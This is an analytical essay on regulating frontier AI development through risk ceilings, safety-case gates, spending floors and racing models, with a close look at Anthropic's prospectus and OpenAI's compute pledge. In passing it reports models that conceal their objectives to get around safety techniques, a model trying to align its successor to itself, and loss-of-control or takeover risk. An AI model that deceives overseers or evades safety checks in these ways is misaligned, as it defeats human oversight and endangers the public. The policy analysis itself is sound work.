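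An advantage of the cap is that a company can choose how to meet it. It might slow down, pay for heavier monitoring, or use an algorithm that is ten times less efficient but safer. If it catches a model trying to align its successor to itself, it can withdraw that model, which a general speed limit would not require. The company would also need plans for events such as a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and the assessors would need reason to believe that managers would follow those plans.

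Lifland and colleagues derive the 1 percent from the scenario that Gan also uses, in which the risk is 75 percent over 18 months at full speed. The regime lowers the risk to about 40 percent, which comes to just under 1 percent per company per month when spread over three companies and 18 months. If the regime stretched the period to 30 months, the average would be nearer 0.6 percent.

For comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. A month has about 730 hours, so 1 percent a month is roughly 14,000 times that hourly rate, for a far worse outcome. A country could pass this test every month and still face a 40 percent chance of losing control. The cap is this high because Lifland and colleagues suggest basing it on what the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China. It reflects what is feasible, which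 may be much less safe than what later generations could reasonably accept.

The proposal lists other weaknesses. Companies will press the assessors for low estimates of risk. A cap on near-term risk gives little reward for safety research whose benefits come years later, and it is hard for assessors to estimate the danger that a rival steals or copies a model. A government could also punish a company it dislikes through judgments that nobody can prove were biased, which would be harder under a rule that sets a fixed share of computing power.

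### Can a ceiling and a deadline both hold?

A government will probably drop a ceiling that lets a rival overtake its companies. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can guarantee both a ceiling and a deadline, meaning that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months later than at full speed. The answer depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. In the model, the hazard rate is

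(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model of the current capability in use, and it adds up month by month. The danger of each step to a stronger model is k, so moving faster packs more of it into a month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and every 0.69 added to it halves the hazard. Gan sets the ceiling at 4.92 percent a month for three companies together, about 1.6 percent each. The argument then runs as follows:

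1. With no safety knowledge, the final model's h would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Getting under the ceiling therefore takes at least 5.84 halvings.
3. With every chip on safety research, and research as productive as the scenario assumes, each halving takes 2.94 months, which makes 17.2 months in all.
4. Full-speed development takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30.
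5. So if safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 57 percent, as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

The true threshold is above 57 percent, because a company that puts all its chips on safety research never builds the final model. Gan's practical plan is to put every chip on safety research for a year and then follow the full-speed development path 12 months late. Computing power quadruples over that year, so capability research then needs one-eighth of the chips instead of half, and the rest can stay on safety research. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. If safety research is between 57 and 69 percent as productive as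 assumed, it is unknown whether any plan can keep both promises.

The same arithmetic limits how strict a cap can be. For an industry-wide cap of 0.1 percent a month, step 3 gives about 34 months, so the regulator would miss the deadline even if safety research worked as well as assumed. Somebody would then have to choose between a looser cap and a longer delay, and it is better to make that choice openly and in advance.

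If safety research is less productive than assumed, a ceiling delays companies. In one version, they fall 25 months behind when research is half as productive as assumed and 52 months behind when it is a quarter as productive. Fixed floors leave the dates unchanged and let the risk rise instead. If safety research achieves nothing, the floors in Gan's scenario make catastrophe 5.4 percentage points more likely than it is at full speed, because developers spend longer with each dangerous model.

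In the main scenario, a year-long safety pause works best at the start, because early knowledge protects every later model. If stronger models triple the productivity of safety research and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best start moves to month 9. But even when a pause minimises total risk, the hazard can still exceed the monthly cap before or after it. In this variant, the hazard reaches at least 4.92 percent at some point, whenever a year-long pause starts.

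A monthly ceiling also does little to limit the total risk. If companies ran at the limit for all 30 months, they would together create a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75 percent at full speed. Gan's simulated plans do far better because their hazard stays below the cap for most of the period. A regulator worried that companies will use their full allowance should also cap the total risk over the period.

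### One model, two estimates

Suppose a finished model would speed up cures enough to add one year to average life expectancy. One assessor puts the risk of catastrophe from releasing it at 0.1 percent and another at 5 percent. Both are competent and have seen the same evidence.

| Form | Answer | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit weight | Almost a tie | How much each assessor counts, and whether future people count |
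| Risk ceiling of 1 percent a month | Usually no | The averaging rule and the period |
| Spending floor | Yes, if the company has met it | The company's accounts |
| Gate | Not yet | Who has to convince whom |

Bostrom used an average of 40 remaining years of life. On that figure, the optimist's 0.1 percent risk shortens the expected life of each person alive today by about two weeks, and the pessimist's 5 percent risk shortens it by two years. Weighting the two assessors equally gives a loss of 1.02 years, slightly more than the one year gained, so the answer is no. If the pessimist's weight falls from 50 to 48 percent, the loss drops to just under one year and the answer becomes yes. If a trillion future people count, even the optimist's figure implies a billion expected deaths, and the answer is no whichever assessor is right.

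Suppose a few months of testing would show who is right, and the agency released the model only if it was the optimist. At even odds, that plan is worth about 0.48 years of life per person, minus whatever is lost to the delay, whereas releasing now is worth slightly less than nothing. The cost-benefit calculation is therefore useful here, because it supports spending money on resolving the disagreement.

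Suppose first that both estimates refer to the coming month. Their simple average is 2.55 percent, which is above the ceiling, so the model fails. With a weighted average, it would pass only if the pessimist's weight were below about 18 percent. The model would also pass if the government used the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures multiplied together), which is 0.7 percent. It would pass too if the estimates referred to a full year, because 5 percent spread evenly over a year is only 0.43 percent a month. The ceiling therefore gives a clear answer if the government fixes the period and the averaging rule before anyone sees the numbers. However, an assessor can move either kind of average by exaggerating, and using only the highest estimate would give every assessor a veto.

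The spending floor gives the easiest answer and the least informative one. It would be the same if both assessors had said 50 percent.

If the gate requires the developer to convince the reviewers, a fifty-fold disagreement between competent assessors is a sign that the developer's argument has a flaw, and there is no need to average their estimates. The government could still let a few secure medical laboratories use the model while the developer runs the tests most likely to change an assessor's mind. That would preserve some of the cures, but it would not remove any danger that comes from running the model at all. The gate is the best default for this case because a wrong refusal delays medical progress by months, while a wrong release is irreversible. It only works if the government chooses the reviewers. If one favourable review is enough and the developer picks the reviewer, the developer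 will choose an optimist and get approval.

### Can anyone measure the risk?

All of this assumes that figures like 0.1 and 5 percent are meaningful. Westover (2026) doubts that they are meaningful enough in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published on the AI Futures Project's own blog. Westover argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgment while under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies would probably carry on as before with the reviewers' approval.

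Others share the premise. The UK government's AI Security Institute has written that it is not yet possible to build full safety cases that scale. The forum post *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* criticises people in AI safety who plan as though companies will produce such cases for the most dangerous systems. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put defining the harms and acceptable risks first among ten gaps in British policy.

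Westover's second objection is that blocking dangerous releases does nothing about stolen algorithms and may stop a company too late. This objection is stronger against a release gate than against the AI Futures Project's ceiling, which covers everything a company does and applies every month. The two sides also agree more about the order of steps than the title of Westover's post implies. Westover wants fixed limits first, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research, while scientists learn to assess risk. Lifland and colleagues also start with simpler limits and treat their safety-case regime as the last and most difficult stage.

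The usual reply is that other industries don't wait for agreement. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk for the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries, and developers must then show that their products are suitably safe. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) calls for the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

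These precedents support only part of the reply. Engineers can test aircraft parts until they fail and combine the results into an estimate for the whole aircraft, but nobody can observe a rate of AI takeovers. Pricing a terrorist attack shows how much it would cost but not how likely it is. The precedents do show that regulators can act while experts disagree, as long as a public body has the authority to choose a method and make companies use it.

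For AI, that body and that method mostly don't exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that OpenAI put to policymakers. It finds that the framework describes the blocking of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the rest depends on. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, would have federal agencies and national laboratories publish hazard levels for AI within six months, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. These levels would at least give assessors a shared standard, even when they disagree about how to apply it.

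Fixed limits are a sensible way to start, but they don't avoid the measurement problem. Choosing a six-month lag over a two-month or two-year one depends on a guess about the danger, and nobody has to write that guess down. Better measurement would also reduce the services lost to caution. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who could show that safety research is at least as productive as assumed, instead of only 69 percent as productive, could keep both the ceiling and the deadline while giving up 4.1 percent of five years of customer services instead of 13 percent.

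## Why profit and competition pull against safety spending

A frontier developer that could measure the risk exactly might still spend too little on reducing it. Suppose it is deciding whether to hold back its next model for a month of testing. Waiting would delay revenue, and investors are impatient to be paid. Most of the people the testing would protect are neither shareholders nor customers of the developer, which makes their protection an externality. A rival could also use the month to get ahead and win business the developer would otherwise have had, in the kind of competition economists call a contest.

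These forces need to be considered separately because fixing one can leave the others in place. More patient shareholders would still worry about a rival getting ahead, and a developer with no rivals would still bear only part of the harm it risks causing.

The idea that a race by itself weakens safety goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The danger rises with the number of teams and their hostility to one another. It also rises with how much they know about each other's progress, because a team that knows a rival is close knows how much safety to give up to stay ahead.

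### A race between three developers

Gan puts numbers on all three forces in the racing model of November 2026. Three equal developers start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that outperforms top experts. Each picks one share of its computing power for capability research and sticks to it. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and customers get whatever is left. Each developer tries to maximise this product:

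chance that nobody causes a catastrophe × discount for finishing late × (value it keeps anyway + prize × chance of winning the prize)

A catastrophe at any of the three developers wipes out all of them. The prize is commercial leadership, which is worth three times what a developer keeps whether or not it wins. A developer that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three finish together. The discount rate is 3 percent a year.

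If three evenly matched developers compete for a prize worth 3, and each keeps a value of 1 whether or not it wins, each expects to be worth 2. Finishing a month early raises a developer's chance of winning from 33.3 to 35 percent. That adds about 0.05, or 2.5 percent of its expected value, and receiving that value sooner adds another 0.25 percent. So a developer will delay a month only if doing so raises its chance of survival by at least 2.75 percent (in relative terms). But a developer that slows down alone makes only its own models safer, and they account for a third of the danger. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay by everyone would raise the chance of survival by about 8.25 percent.

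A common rule that binds every developer changes this calculation. If all three finish a month later, none falls behind the others, so each loses only the 0.25 percent and gets the whole improvement in safety. Waiting is then worthwhile whenever a month's delay raises the chance of survival by more than 0.25 percent, which is one thirty-third of the racing threshold.

Delay helps in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. At racing speed, an extra month cuts risk by about 10.8 percent through better safety knowledge but adds back 2.6 percent through longer exposure to each dangerous model. If safety research produced no new knowledge, even a common rule would not slow development.

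In the main scenario, the racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 5.8 percent. They put only 0.06 percent of their computing power into capability research, but computing power doubles every six months, so by the end that 0.06 percent is more than all the computing power a developer had at the start.

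The developers themselves would be better off under the common rule. Multiplying the chance of survival by the discount gives each company about 79 percent of its full value, compared with 24 percent in the race. An industry that cared only about its joint profits would therefore take almost four times as long as these companies do. On this account, most of the harm from seeking profit comes from companies competing for it.

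These numbers describe the AI Futures Project's scenario with Gan's assumptions added, and are not estimates of what will happen. Much of the benefit also comes from years of delay that a government might not allow. If the common rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47 percent.

### How much the contest explains

Gan's model can remove the externality and the contest separately. Without the contest, the prize goes to a random developer regardless of speed. Without the externality, each developer takes into account all of the danger from its own research, rather than a third of it. The 37-month figure in the table follows from Gan's formula for finishing dates, and the other figures are Gan's own.

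| Forces at work besides impatience | Gain in survival needed to wait a month | Capability research, share of computing power | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

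Moving from the race to the common rule lowers risk by 69 percentage points. The contest's share of that reduction depends on whether it is removed before or after the externality. Removing the contest first lowers risk by 63 points, or 91 percent of the total. Removing the externality first lowers risk by 42 points, which leaves 27 points, or 39 percent, for the contest. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent. Neither order is the correct one, because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger needs three times as much safety in return for giving up any private advantage, including its chance of the prize.

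The 65 percent figure depends heavily on an assumption, because Gan has no measurement of how strongly the market rewards arriving first. The model assumes that developers put half their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to whatever would make that choice rational. With a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, impatience and the externality can justify only 0.75 of the 8.25 percent, so the contest has to account for the rest. With a 25 percent chance, the contest's share falls to 69 percent if it is counted first and 20 percent if it is counted second, an average of 44 percent. Below about 11.8 percent, the model doesn't need a contest, because impatience and the externality alone would push developers past the assumed share.

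To explain developers' behaviour, we need to know how much risk they believe they are running. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). That isn't quite the probability in the model, which assumes a full-speed race. If developers act on numbers in that range, competition could explain anything from none of the gap to most of it. They may be racing partly because they think the danger is modest.

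The model's externality is also narrow, covering only the damage that one developer's catastrophe does to the other two companies. The calculation leaves out the lives of everyone else and the benefits that customers would get from earlier models. A result that gives the contest the larger share therefore can't show that the contest matters more than the harm to outsiders. A common rule designed to maximise the developers' profits could still be far from what the public would choose.

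Adding competitors makes the race worse in this scenario. Two developers would put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four would put in 95 percent, the model's maximum, with an 81 percent chance. More companies share the blame for any disaster, and each has more rivals it might take customers from. This is awkward for governments that usually encourage new entrants, although the model leaves out lower prices and competition's other benefits to customers.

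### If everyone published everything

In Gan's model, developers slow down to the pace of the common rule if they all have to publish each capability finding as soon as they make it. This may be surprising, since each company could build on the others' work and progress faster.

When all three companies publish their research, extra work by one helps them all finish sooner, so it gains no lead. That extra work speeds up progress by a third as much as the same effort from all three would, so the company gets a third of the benefit of finishing sooner and a third of the added danger. Because the benefit and the danger shrink by the same factor, the company makes the same choice that the whole industry would make.

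As in the economics of patents, companies do less research when rivals can use the results for free. Governments grant patents to correct that, but here the research companies skip is dangerous, so the shortfall offers some protection.

But the result holds only if companies publish all their research immediately. If they publish three months late, each has a three-month lead to race for. Keeping some research secret also gives them a private reason to hurry, and foreign rivals could read the published findings without joining the arrangement. Releasing the weights of a finished AI model (the numbers that determine how it behaves) falls far short of this requirement, because the company has kept its findings secret until then. The model behind this result also measures shared research by the average of the three companies' efforts, which leaves out the time they would save by not repeating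 each other's experiments. That saving could speed up research considerably.

The model also leaves out misuse. Its catastrophe is a loss of control, so giving everyone the means to build dangerous systems adds nothing to the risk in the model, though it might add a great deal in practice. The example supports Gan's explanation of why companies hurry, but it is a weak argument for making them publish.

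### What customers will pay for

The developers in Gan's model care only about the value of their companies at the end of the race, not about sales along the way, so customers have no way to reward a safer product. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, adds a way for customers to do this in a model where a single AI provider sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers.

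A travel agency's chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which could damage the agency's reputation or lead to a fine. The model's provider can reduce such accidents by training the model on more safety data. It then bargains with each agency over the fee, and the agencies can do further safety training on their own data before they compete for customers. Agencies will pay more for a safer model because it saves them money, so the provider has a reason to invest in safety even if it never pays for an accident itself.

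Competition among the agencies usually raises their safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins customers from the others, and it ignores their losses when deciding how much to spend. With five agencies selling fairly similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's measure of similarity, which runs from 0 to 1), each values a cut in its own costs at about 2.3 times what the cut is worth to the industry. If doubling the safety data halves the avoidable accidents, each agency then aims for about 53 percent more data than the industry would choose collectively.

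But adding competitors doesn't always increase safety, because it also lowers profits, and an agency with fewer sales has less to protect. In the same example, going from two agencies to five lowers the amount of safety data each one aims for by about 17 percent. The provider can reverse this effect when it has many customers, because a single round of training then improves all of their products.

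The provider tends to do too little safety training because every agency benefits from it, but the provider receives only part of that benefit in fees. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power, the agencies pay a fixed subscription, and the provider's data is only moderately useful for the agencies' own tasks. As long as the agencies still do some safety training themselves, the provider collects a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the provider to collect more, but they negotiate separately, so they don't make that offer. Charging by the token (by the amount of text processed) weakens the provider's incentive further.

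Tsoy also works out what a regulator could do about this, assuming perfect enforcement:

| Measure | Effect on safety | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for the agencies' finished products | Rises if the standard exceeds what they already do | Agencies may give up using AI |
| Audit that sets a minimum for the provider | Never falls, but may not rise | A strict minimum may drive the provider out |
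| Larger fines for accidents | Rises | Lower profits and slower adoption |
| Subsidy for safety work | Rises if the right party gets it | Costs public money |

The audit may achieve nothing because agencies respond to a safer model by doing less safety work. They cut their own effort by exactly as much as the provider adds, until the provider alone does more than the total they wanted. This may be cheaper, but the traveller's chatbot is only as safe as before. A subsidy to the provider can fail in the same way, so it should go to the agencies while they are still doing their own training. Moving an existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider charges more to cover it.

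Tsoy's results give reason to doubt that profit and safety always conflict. They cover accidents that developers can reduce with more training data, such as toxic language, unqualified advice and help with misconduct. The paper explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

### Harms that no customer pays to avoid

When an agency buys a safer chatbot, only that agency gets fewer complaints. But if it pays to make a catastrophe less likely, everyone, including its competitors, gets the same protection for free.

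Suppose a developer has a million customers, and a safety programme paid for by all of them would cut each person's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that is worth $10,000 to each customer. But if the size of the programme depends on total sales, one customer's payment reduces their own risk by only a millionth as much, which is worth one cent to them. So a customer who thinks the programme is an excellent idea can still sensibly buy the cheaper model.

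Other harms fall between the bad legal advice and the catastrophe. When someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital may never have bought anything from the developer. The attacker may well be a paying customer who prefers weaker safeguards. Customers also can't easily pay for safety they can't see. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If the developer struggles to tell an aligned model from one that hides its aims, a customer such as a travel agency can't be expected to do so.

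Some safety work both meets customers' needs and improves long-run safety. A bank, for example, wants an AI agent that stays within its permissions, and such an agent is probably also easier to control. Customers should therefore pay for much of this work. Developers have much less commercial reason to pay for controls on models they use only internally, because those models have no customers. Yet in November 2026, employees were most worried about the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic.

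### What Anthropic told investors

Shareholders could in principle demand the safety that customers won't pay for. Anthropic's October prospectus told investors about the risks before they bought shares. By Nolan's count, it devotes about 94 of roughly 300 pages to threats to the business, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern the company says people inside it share. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or corrupt the training of later models. The company also warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

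These warnings are unusually frank, but they may have little effect on the price at which Anthropic can raise money. Investors normally pay less for a company that might fail. But if the failure is human extinction, an investor who foresaw it and sold in time would have no use for the money. The share price therefore mostly reflects what the company will be worth if humanity survives, and it can stay high even when shareholders believe the warnings. Lesser disasters could still lower the price, because investors would survive to bear the losses if a lawsuit or a ban ruined the company.

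The financial pages describe a fast-growing business with large spending commitments. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, cites a Reuters account from September, before the filing became public, which said that revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 and the company lost $42 billion. Without a $34 billion accounting charge, the loss was about $8 billion. The same account put computing commitments at $518 billion, compared with $441 billion in Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, and up to $567 billion in Forlini's report, presumably because the totals count different contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that these commitments are fixed, while customers can leave at any time.

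Because of this, a fall in revenue would put pressure on safety decisions. A company could afford a bad year if its largest cost shrank along with its sales. Anthropic would have to keep paying for computing power even as sales fell, and releasing a stronger model is an obvious way to bring customers back. At its second-quarter rate of spending, six weeks of computing power costs about $2.6 billion, whether the chips are training a new model or doing something safer. Moving chips from capability research to safety research therefore adds nothing to that bill, but Anthropic would lose revenue later if the next model were late and customers had gone elsewhere.

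Borrowing spreads the pressure beyond the developers. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI financing was adding to risks in the financial system, Reuters reported, with the largest cloud companies on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. Some of those companies are counting on payments from developers such as Anthropic. Bondholders receive nothing extra if AI succeeds spectacularly, so they have less reason than shareholders to favour a gamble, but they need their interest payments to keep arriving. A long pause in AI sales would worry them even if it eventually made the industry more valuable.

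### The market's response to a delay

In June, before Anthropic's IPO, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's legal duty to balance profit against a public purpose could lead some investors to discount the shares. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earned from its best models. The offering still raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

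An early test came on 30 November, eleven days after trading began, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. He said no particular incident had prompted it. The company was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened.

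One morning's trading can't establish that investors reward caution. Amodei's essay also called for binding regulation of the whole industry, which might help a company that already has heavy safeguards. Rumours had circulated over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which some traders may have taken as a sign of how strong its models were. The shares were also already volatile. Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) recorded that they had fallen 6 percent before the market opened on 20 November, the day after their debut and ten days before the delay became public.

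The delay was also too short to reveal much. In Gan's model, finishing six weeks later costs a developer about 4 percent of its expected value, before counting any gain in safety. Investors who ignored catastrophe might therefore lower the share price by 4 percent, which would be hard to detect among swings of 6 or 7 percent. The episode does count against the claim that any delay will immediately lower the share price. A six-month delay during which a rival took Anthropic's customers would be a much better test.

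The co-founders and a trust control most of the company's votes, so outside investors who disliked the delay could do little except sell their shares.

### Are listed companies short-sighted?

Many people who worry about Anthropic and OpenAI going public fear more generally that stock markets make managers sacrifice the future for the next quarter's results. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80 percent said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project even if that sacrificed some value. Safety research is also discretionary, and outsiders would find it hard to notice a cut. But the survey shows only what executives said they would do, not how much long-term value companies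 actually lost.

In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015) compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The listed companies invested substantially less and responded less when investment opportunities improved, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. Pressure from the stock market would produce this pattern. However, the study measured investment in fixed assets, which frontier developers show little reluctance to buy. If short-termism affects them, it is more likely to show up in how they use their chips than in how many they buy.

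Cancer research is a closer comparison, because it involves choosing between quick projects and slow ones. Trials take longer when patients live longer (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015). A company testing a drug for advanced cancer may know within months whether it extends life. Testing a treatment for early-stage cancer, or a way to prevent cancer, may take many years, while the patent, which usually starts before the trials, runs out. Private companies ran far fewer of these slow trials than the medical need would suggest. The paper, *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, estimates that the missing research led to the loss of 890,000 years of life among Americans diagnosed with cancer in a single year.

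The cancer study couldn't fully separate the effect of impatient investors from that of fixed patent terms, either of which would discourage slow research. AI developers have a similar problem even without patents. If a lead over rivals lasts six months, safety work that pays off in three years does nothing to protect that lead, and a company with perfectly patient owners might still neglect it. The study also found more private research where companies could use a quick substitute for survival, such as blood counts in leukaemia. A trusted early measure of whether a safety method works might similarly increase private research on AI safety, although a bad measure would direct money to methods that scored well whether or not they worked.

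Mark Roe, a professor of corporate law, doubts that stock markets do much of this damage. In *Missing the Target* (2022), he argues that if they did, research spending across the American economy should have fallen as market pressure grew, but it rose. Investors have also paid high prices for technology companies whose profits lay far in the future. Anthropic fits this description. Morningstar put its reported target valuation of $2 trillion at about 31 times its annualised revenue in July, a price that makes sense only to people who expect large profits many years from now.

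Roe's more important point for AI is that critics often blame short horizons for harm that companies do because it falls on other people. A factory owner who plans to keep the business for fifty years may still pollute the river the whole time. Similarly, a patient shareholder in a frontier developer could want the company to race now so that it dominates the 2040s. Longer holding periods for shares, or executive bonuses that pay out after ten years, would not remove that reason to race.

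Impatience still matters somewhat, because the externality magnifies it. In Gan's model, raising the discount rate from 3 to 12 percent a year would raise the racing threshold from 8.25 to 10.5 percent, almost exactly as much as adding a fourth developer would. Cutting the rate to zero would lower the threshold only to 7.5 percent, all of which would come from the contest between developers.

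## Requiring developers to spend a set share on safety

Patient shareholders would still want their company to win the race, so a government that wants more safety work may have to require it. A spending floor requires developers to devote at least a set share of their resources to safety.

### A share of what?

A floor can apply to the research budget, computing power or staff, and the choice can determine whether a developer complies. Suppose a developer spends 80 percent of its research budget on computing power and 20 percent on researchers. If safety gets 6 percent of the computing power and 20 percent of the researchers, it gets 8.8 percent of the budget. The developer would pass a 10 percent floor on staff but fail the same floor on computing power or budget.

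Staff are easy to count, but a headcount doesn't show whether researchers have the chips to run large experiments. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has cautioned that the share of chips used for safety doesn't capture the whole effort either, because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model does.

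In the best-known proposal, published in *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. Moving every researcher to safety would bring the example developer's safety share to only 24.8 percent, so it couldn't reach a third by reassigning people alone. If a fifth of its staff stayed on safety, it would need to give safety about 37 percent of its research computing power to reach a third. "Ethical use" also covers work that has little to do with catastrophe, so a company could meet this minimum without doing much about the largest risks.

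Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring developers to spend at least about 25 percent of their total computing power, including what they use to serve customers, on safety. A company could meet this floor with its own research or by donating computing power to outside safety nonprofits. Lifland and colleagues would start the floor near 5 percent, and they want the government to pilot one of 5 to 20 percent now.

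These spending floors cost far more than the safety tests that lawmakers usually debate. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of such tests at perhaps $25 million for a large company, about a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run.

Anthropic estimates that safety took about 6 percent of its research computing power in one July week, which is still the best figure for actual spending. Research led by AI systems took about 12 percent in the same week, EconoTimes reports. A 25 percent floor on all computing power would raise safety's share nearly sixfold, from about 4 percent. At its second-quarter rate of spending, the company would have to move about $1.2 billion a quarter to safety. A single week is a poor basis for a law, but better figures may come. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier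 labs* says Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these numbers from inside the company.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI made a voluntary commitment of this kind in July 2023, when it pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It formed a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to do the research. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the work, that the team never came close to receiving 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

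The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" in 2023, and OpenAI kept buying chips. If its computing power doubled every year, the pledged amount would fall from 20 percent of the total to 5 percent after two years and 1.25 percent after four. If OpenAI meant to spread that amount over the four years, the share would have started at only about 5 percent.

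OpenAI never published a schedule or a running total, and no outsider was responsible for checking its progress. The people best placed to notice a shortfall worked for OpenAI. A legal floor could fix these faults by defining the total, updating it as the company grows and giving an auditor access to the records. The shortfall is therefore weak evidence against legal floors. It is better evidence that a safety team competing with product teams for chips will often lose, even when one of the company's co-founders helps lead it.

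### The argument for a floor

The case for making the share compulsory has three premises:

1. More safety work makes a catastrophe less likely.
2. Developers do less of this work than it is worth to society.
3. A regulator can tell safety work from other work.
4. So a regulator should require developers to do more of it.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the required work adds to what developers would have done anyway, and if they don't cancel its benefit by doing something more dangerous.

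### How much risk extra safety research removes

Gan's model of computing power gives the most detailed answer so far. Safety research starts with 5 percent of computing power, and a regulator then moves chips to it from customers. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of their services over the period, or about two months of average service.

Within that limit, safety can receive 14.8 percent of computing power throughout, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. Beyond that, the returns from extra chips diminish quickly. Even if customers kept only 4.3 percent of computing power and safety received 45.7 percent, the chance of catastrophe would still be 31 percent.

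Timing the safety share well helps nearly as much as raising it by several points. Gan's best two-stage plan gives safety 25.8 percent for about the first 12 months and 5 percent for the last six. Customers lose the same 11.5 percent, but the risk falls to 52.1 percent because knowledge gained early protects every later model. Chips are also scarcer and models weaker at the start, so customers lose less from each point moved to safety. If the risk from full-speed development is 25 percent instead of 75, a more finely timed plan of this kind lowers it to 14 percent.

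Lifland and colleagues recommend the opposite order, starting near 5 percent and rising to 25. Reversing Gan's two stages, with 5 percent for 12 months and then 25.8 percent for six, leaves a 67 percent risk by the same formulas. Regulators still have a good reason to start low, because they need practice before they can enforce a large floor. But they should get that practice before the dangerous period begins, which the pilots proposed by Lifland and colleagues would allow. Gan finds that the best share for safety, relative to the share for customers, could rise over time only if stronger models made safety research more than three times as productive.

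The extra chips could also come from capability research, which would delay better models. Customers lose most from a delay if they could use all the research chips as soon as development ends. In that case, Gan finds that the chips for a modest increase in safety work should come from those serving customers. But when research already takes a very large share of the chips, cutting that share by one percentage point delays progress less. Above a research share of about 64 percent, customers lose less if the extra chips come from capability research, whatever happens to the research chips after development ends. Since paying customers account for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing power, Gan concludes that the company should take the extra chips from capability research. That conclusion is less certain because the rest of the spending isn't all on research.

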